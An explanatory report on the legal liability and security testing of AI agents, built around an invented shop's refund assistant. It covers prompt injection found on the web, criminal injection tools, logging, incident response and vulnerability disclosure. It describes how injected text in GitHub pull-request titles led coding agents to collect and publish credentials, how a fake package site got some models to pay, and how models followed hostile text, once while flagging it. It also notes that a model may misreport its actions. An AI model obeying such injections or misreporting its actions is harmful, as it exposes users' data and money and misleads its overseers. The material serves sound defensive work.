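The owner of an agent can't easily disown a promise the agent makes. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight, and its chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to a page that said the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

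In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that the airline couldn't expect a customer to check one part of the site against another.

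The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts in Canada or elsewhere. But it applied ordinary negligence law, so other courts could well follow its reasoning. The case also involved an honest customer, Moffatt, who relied on a mistake. A thief who tricked the invented assistant into promising $500 couldn't claim to have reasonably relied on the promise. An honest customer given false information because of someone else's injection would be in much the same position as Moffatt.

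In the United States, no general federal law requires companies to test agents before release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A vendor that advertised tests it had never run would risk a deception case. To call weak security unfair, the FTC must show that it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. If a shop's assistant leaks a customer's address, the FTC may easily show that she couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, because she didn't choose the assistant.

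Courts have supported this use of the law, but they expect the FTC to be specific. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the agency pursue a hotel company over poor data security. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to adopt a reasonable security programme, because the order didn't say clearly enough what the laboratory had to do. An order to make an agent reasonably resistant to prompt injection could also be too vague until there is an accepted way of testing for it.

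A person harmed by an agent can also sue for negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose the shop would spend $2,000 to build and test a check on who may see an order, and without the check there is a 10 percent chance of a leak that would cost customers $50,000. The expected harm is $5,000, so leaving out the check would look careless. In practice, juries rarely get such clear figures, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses.

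Contracts matter most between the shop and its suppliers. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over some period. If the shop pays $500 a month and the limit is a year's fees, it can recover at most $6,000, less than the $9,500 it could lose over a weekend. The shop is in a stronger position to negotiate that limit before it signs than after an attack.

### Products that no specific testing duty covers

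The table shows which products are covered by a specific duty to test, meaning a rule that requires someone to test the product itself for security. The last row refers to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on technology risk in finance.

| Product | Specific duty to test it |
|---|---|
| Hosted assistant that answers customers and pays refunds | None |
| Hosted agent that manages a user's email and calendar through a website | None |
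| A company's own agent for writing reports or sorting fault tickets | None |
| Coding agent that users install, sold in the EU | Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 December 2027 |
| Agent that screens job applicants in the EU | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU bank's assistant, if it supports a critical or important function | Digital Operational Resilience Act, since January 2025 |

The first three rows describe much of what businesses buy, including the invented assistant, and more general laws can still apply to these products. For example, if the assistant handles the personal data of people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires appropriate security, which can include regularly testing the safeguards. But a company could respond to such a rule with a conventional test of its servers and databases, without sending the model a hostile email.

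For these products, the buyer's contract is the most practical way to require testing. The shop could require the platform's maker to test the agent with the refund tool connected, hand over the full results, and give 30 days' notice before changing the model. A small shop may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. If the maker refuses, the shop can still test a copy of the agent with fake money, and keep the refund tool switched off until the agent passes.

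## Monitoring and repair after release

Once the invented shop's assistant is answering real customers, the shop has to watch for attacks its tests didn't include. How much effort this deserves depends partly on how many people are attempting attacks. The earlier figure of one hostile email in a thousand was invented, and researchers have much better measurements of injections on the public web than in email.

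### How common injections are on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, archived in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, partly in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Examples from two services that scan internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the apparent aims of these injections, some of which had more than one.

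| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose bots, for example by asking for a telltale word | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

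Website operators had put 78 percent of these texts on their own sites, often to keep out programs that copy content. Users had added only 1.4 percent, for example in comments. Most of the theft attempts targeted customer-support agents, but 13 cases are too few to draw firm conclusions about which agents thieves prefer to target.

The search could find only phrases on its list. It also missed text in images, pages behind a login, and sites that show hostile text only to AI agents. A careful thief would avoid the best-known phrases, so the search probably undercounts theft more than pranks.

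Google searched the same public archive and published its results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each text seemed out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the texts it found were pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, self-promotion, or attempts to keep agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and seemed to be mainly experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

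The number of cases in Google's malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the absolute increase could be small.

Some attempts at theft are clearly serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a page, found by the security firm Forcepoint, that gave agents full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

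Another firm, Zscaler, found a website that posed as the home of a Python package and told visiting agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, four of the 26 models that Zscaler tested in a sandbox made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the requested fee, and there is no evidence that the trick has fooled a real customer's agent.

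Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on 100 of the injections they had collected. They gave each model the page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the hostile text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models that received plain text did worst, following it in 8 percent of runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so these runs don't show how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

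### Tools for sale on criminal forums

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools, relying on research that the security company Proofpoint had released in July. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) says that Proofpoint saw people on closed forums developing such tools and selling them by subscription. These advertisements suggest that sellers expect to find buyers, but they don't show that the tools work or that anyone has used them to rob a company.

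Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a study of 16 criminal forums by the security company Bitsight. Mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP rose by 67 percent between February and August 2026. This figure doesn't show how much interest in injection grew, because it combines three topics and discussion of AI in general rose by 45 percent.

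If injections were as rare in the shop's email as they are on the web, one or two of its 200,000 emails a year would contain one. The true number could easily be much higher, because an attacker can choose to email a shop whose assistant pays refunds, so the shop will have to count the attacks in its own email.

### Recording what the model read

The shop should save the exact text the model received, including invisible characters and any text in pictures. A link to the source is not enough, because the source can change. By January 2026, about a third of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues had found in ordinary page elements no longer appeared. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) describes an attack after which the attacker could restore a harmless title and delete the agent's reply.

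For every tool call, the log should record the parameters, the response and any approval by an employee. It should also identify the versions of the model, instructions and tool descriptions in use. Most importantly, it should link each payment and each saved note to everything the model had read by then. An employee who later finds a hostile email can use those links to trace what the assistant did after reading it.

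The surrounding software has to write the log, because the model may misreport its own actions. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit the log. The shop also has to protect the log, because it contains customers' addresses. In one attack on a coding agent, described below, the stolen credentials also appeared in the job's log. If employees use an AI tool to search the log, the tool will read the hostile text too, so it shouldn't be able to send or change anything.

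### Spotting actions that don't fit the request

Software can check whether a tool call fits the email that led to it. If a customer asks when her parcel will arrive and the assistant requests a refund, the software should hold the payment for an employee. It should also raise an alert if the assistant looks up an order that doesn't belong to the sender, or writes a reply with a link to an outside website. These checks work even when nobody recognises the hostile text as an attack.

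Checking whether each action fits the email that prompted it doesn't catch an undeserved refund, because a refund fits a refund request. To catch one, the shop has to compare emails with one another. In the earlier example, a thief sent the same email from 100 accounts and got 43 refunds. If the software had paused refunds after the third nearly identical email, he would have got about one. But he could have a model reword each email, so the shop would still need its payment limits.

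### Stopping an attack and clearing up

When an alert looks genuine, the shop should first switch off the tool causing the damage. It could disable refunds and limit the assistant to drafting replies while employees handle urgent emails. Employees should save a copy of the logs and the assistant's memory before they change or delete anything else.

The shop should then revoke any credentials the attacker may have seen. An attacker who has copied a key can use it from his own computer even after the shop switches off the assistant. In Bitsight's study, one seller offered a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The shop should therefore set a spending cap on its model key. It should also give each tool its own credential, so that it can revoke one without stopping the other tools.

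Next, employees delete every note that the assistant saved after reading the hostile email, along with any summaries or search indexes that contain those notes. If the log doesn't link notes to emails, they may have to restore the memory to its state before the attack and lose the legitimate notes saved since. They should also end all running sessions, because the hostile text may still be in a context window. They can use the two-session test described earlier to confirm that the false note is gone.

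The shop also has to warn customers whose data may have leaked and check whether any legal reporting deadline applies. It shouldn't switch refunds back on until it has fixed the weakness and repeated the attack tests.

### When to test again

An attack test covers one combination of model, tools and instructions. The shop should repeat it when any of them changes.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
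| New model or model version | All attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New tool or wider permissions | All scenarios, plus new ones that target the tool |
| Edited instructions or tool description | All attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New source of text, such as attachments | Existing attacks, placed in that source |
| Changed filter or other safeguard | All attacks, with the safeguard on and off |
| New attack found in the shop's mail or in public | That attack and many variations of it |

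A platform may also change a hosted model without telling the shop. To catch this, the shop could run 60 varied attacks every night against a copy of the assistant that handles only fake money. If the attack success rate had risen to 5 percent, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one attack succeeded in a night, assuming the attacks are independent. At the earlier estimate of 8 cents per email, this would cost about $5 a night.

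Such a small test would usually miss a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Even at a steady 0.2 percent, at least one attack would succeed on about one night in nine, so a single success doesn't show that the model has changed. The shop should still investigate it, since the same email might work on the real assistant.

### Why CVEs fit these flaws badly

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor and gives the vendor time to fix it. The vendor may pay a bounty. It then normally publishes an advisory describing the flaw and what users should do, and the flaw receives a CVE. Companies can check the CVE's list of affected versions against their installed software, and scanners do this automatically.

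With a hosted service, customers have no version to check and nothing to install. EchoLeak still received a CVE, which shows that the CVE system can cover hosted products. A notice is useful even after the vendor has fixed the vulnerability, because customers may want to search their records for signs of an attack. To do that, they need to know when the service was vulnerable, which they can't learn from a list of version numbers.

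A flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to describe than a flaw in ordinary software. Retraining might reduce an attack's success rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, but no version would be definitely free of the flaw. The severity also depends on the customer's tools, since the same weakness could produce a rude reply in one product and a false refund in another.

It can also be hard to confirm that such a flaw exists. If an attack works one time in ten, a vendor's engineer who tries it five times has a 59 percent chance of never seeing it work. Researchers should therefore report how many times they tried the attack and how many times it worked, and vendors shouldn't close a report after a few failed attempts.

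### Three bounties without a public advisory

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three coding agents that run on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot agent. Guan, a security researcher, found the first flaw alone and worked on the others with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The attacks placed hostile text in material that outsiders can submit, such as the title of a proposed code change. The agents read the text, collected credentials from the computers they ran on, and published them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them.

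Guan reports that Anthropic paid him $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. Lyons reports the same sums and adds that none of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* agrees, except that it lists Google's payment as undisclosed. None of the companies answered Lyons's questions, so most of the evidence comes from Guan, including his quotations from the companies' replies. He quotes GitHub's message awarding the $500.

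The claim that the companies "kept quiet" is not entirely true of Anthropic, which added a warning to the tool's documentation that it "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. A new user might read this warning, but someone who had installed the tool months earlier probably wouldn't. Guan says he knows that some users still run a vulnerable version.

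These were demonstrations, and not every project that used the tools was exposed. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to jobs triggered by changes from an outsider's copy of a project, though some projects override this. An attacker targeting Copilot also needed someone at the project to assign Copilot the hostile task, although that person couldn't see the instructions.

### Whether the behaviour is a vulnerability

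Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical (9.4 out of 10) but told Guan that it hadn't designed the tool to resist prompt injection. On this view, someone who lets the tool read strangers' changes is using it outside its stated limits. Anthropic recommends that a maintainer approve each outside contribution before the tool runs.

GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying that it couldn't reproduce the problem and that this was a known issue without significant security risk. Guan replied by pointing to a filter in Copilot's code that was meant to keep credentials away from the agent's commands. He argued that the exposure could hardly be expected behaviour if the designers had tried to prevent it. GitHub reopened the report and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict.

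The companies have a point about the model, since any agent that reads strangers' text might follow instructions in it, and an advisory for every successful wording would soon be useless. Guan himself says that prompt injection here "is not a bug", because the agents have to read this material to do their job. But an agent that reviews code doesn't need to read every credential on the computer. Letting it do so is an ordinary access fault, which the vendor can fix in a specific version and describe in an advisory.

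A later dispute involved even more conventional software. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Guan found a way around the network limits of Claude Code's sandbox, which an attacker could have combined with prompt injection to steal data. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports Anthropic's reply that it had found and fixed the flaw before receiving his report. Anthropic had recorded the fix in public code on 27 March 2026 and released it in version 2.1.88 four days later.

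Users still had no clear warning about the flaw. ThaiCERT says the release notes didn't mention it and Anthropic didn't assign it a CVE. An attacker who studied the code changes could have noticed the fix, but a user who read only the release notes had no reason to update quickly. The flaw was in installed software with a version number, so the difficulty of describing a model's behaviour doesn't explain the missing CVE. SecurityWeek lists a CVE for another bypass of the same sandbox.

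Because of such gaps, the shop can't rely on CVE alerts to learn about flaws in its platform. It should install updates promptly even when the release notes don't include anything about security, and its contract could require the platform to report any flaw that exposed the shop's data. The shop also needs its own address for vulnerability reports, and a policy under which it accepts reports of prompt injection and asks researchers to test only on orders they placed themselves.

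### Blocking one attack or repairing the cause

After Guan's first report, Anthropic blocked the command he had used to collect the credentials, but he points out that a different command can read the same information. He recommends listing the few tools the agent needs and refusing everything else, and keeping unnecessary credentials off the computer where it runs. An attacker who hijacks such an agent has much less to steal, however the injected text is worded.

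Adding several barriers can still leave the cause of a vulnerability in place, as happened with GitHub's protections for Copilot. GitHub filtered credentials out of the agent's commands, scanned its work for secrets and restricted its network connections. But other programs on the same computer still held the credentials, the scanner missed them when they were disguised, and the agent could send them out through GitHub itself, which the network rules had to allow.

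Filters for known wording take little effort and can be worth having. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections in their collection, so a simple filter would catch most of them. However, most of those injections were nuisances, and a thief can test new wording until some gets past the filter.

Suppose the example shop discovers that it refunded $50 on an order too old to qualify because an email falsely claimed a manager's approval. A filter for that email's wording would stop only the same email or a close copy. The shop could instead have the refund tool check the delivery date itself and look for the manager's approval in the shop's own records.

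To check the repair, a tester would send the original email and several reworded versions, then put the same claim in a delivery note and a photo. She would also replace the model with a small program that requests the forbidden refund directly. If the tool refuses that request, the repair doesn't depend on how the model reads an email. She would then check that a customer with a genuine approval still gets the refund. All of these cases would join the tests that run after every change.
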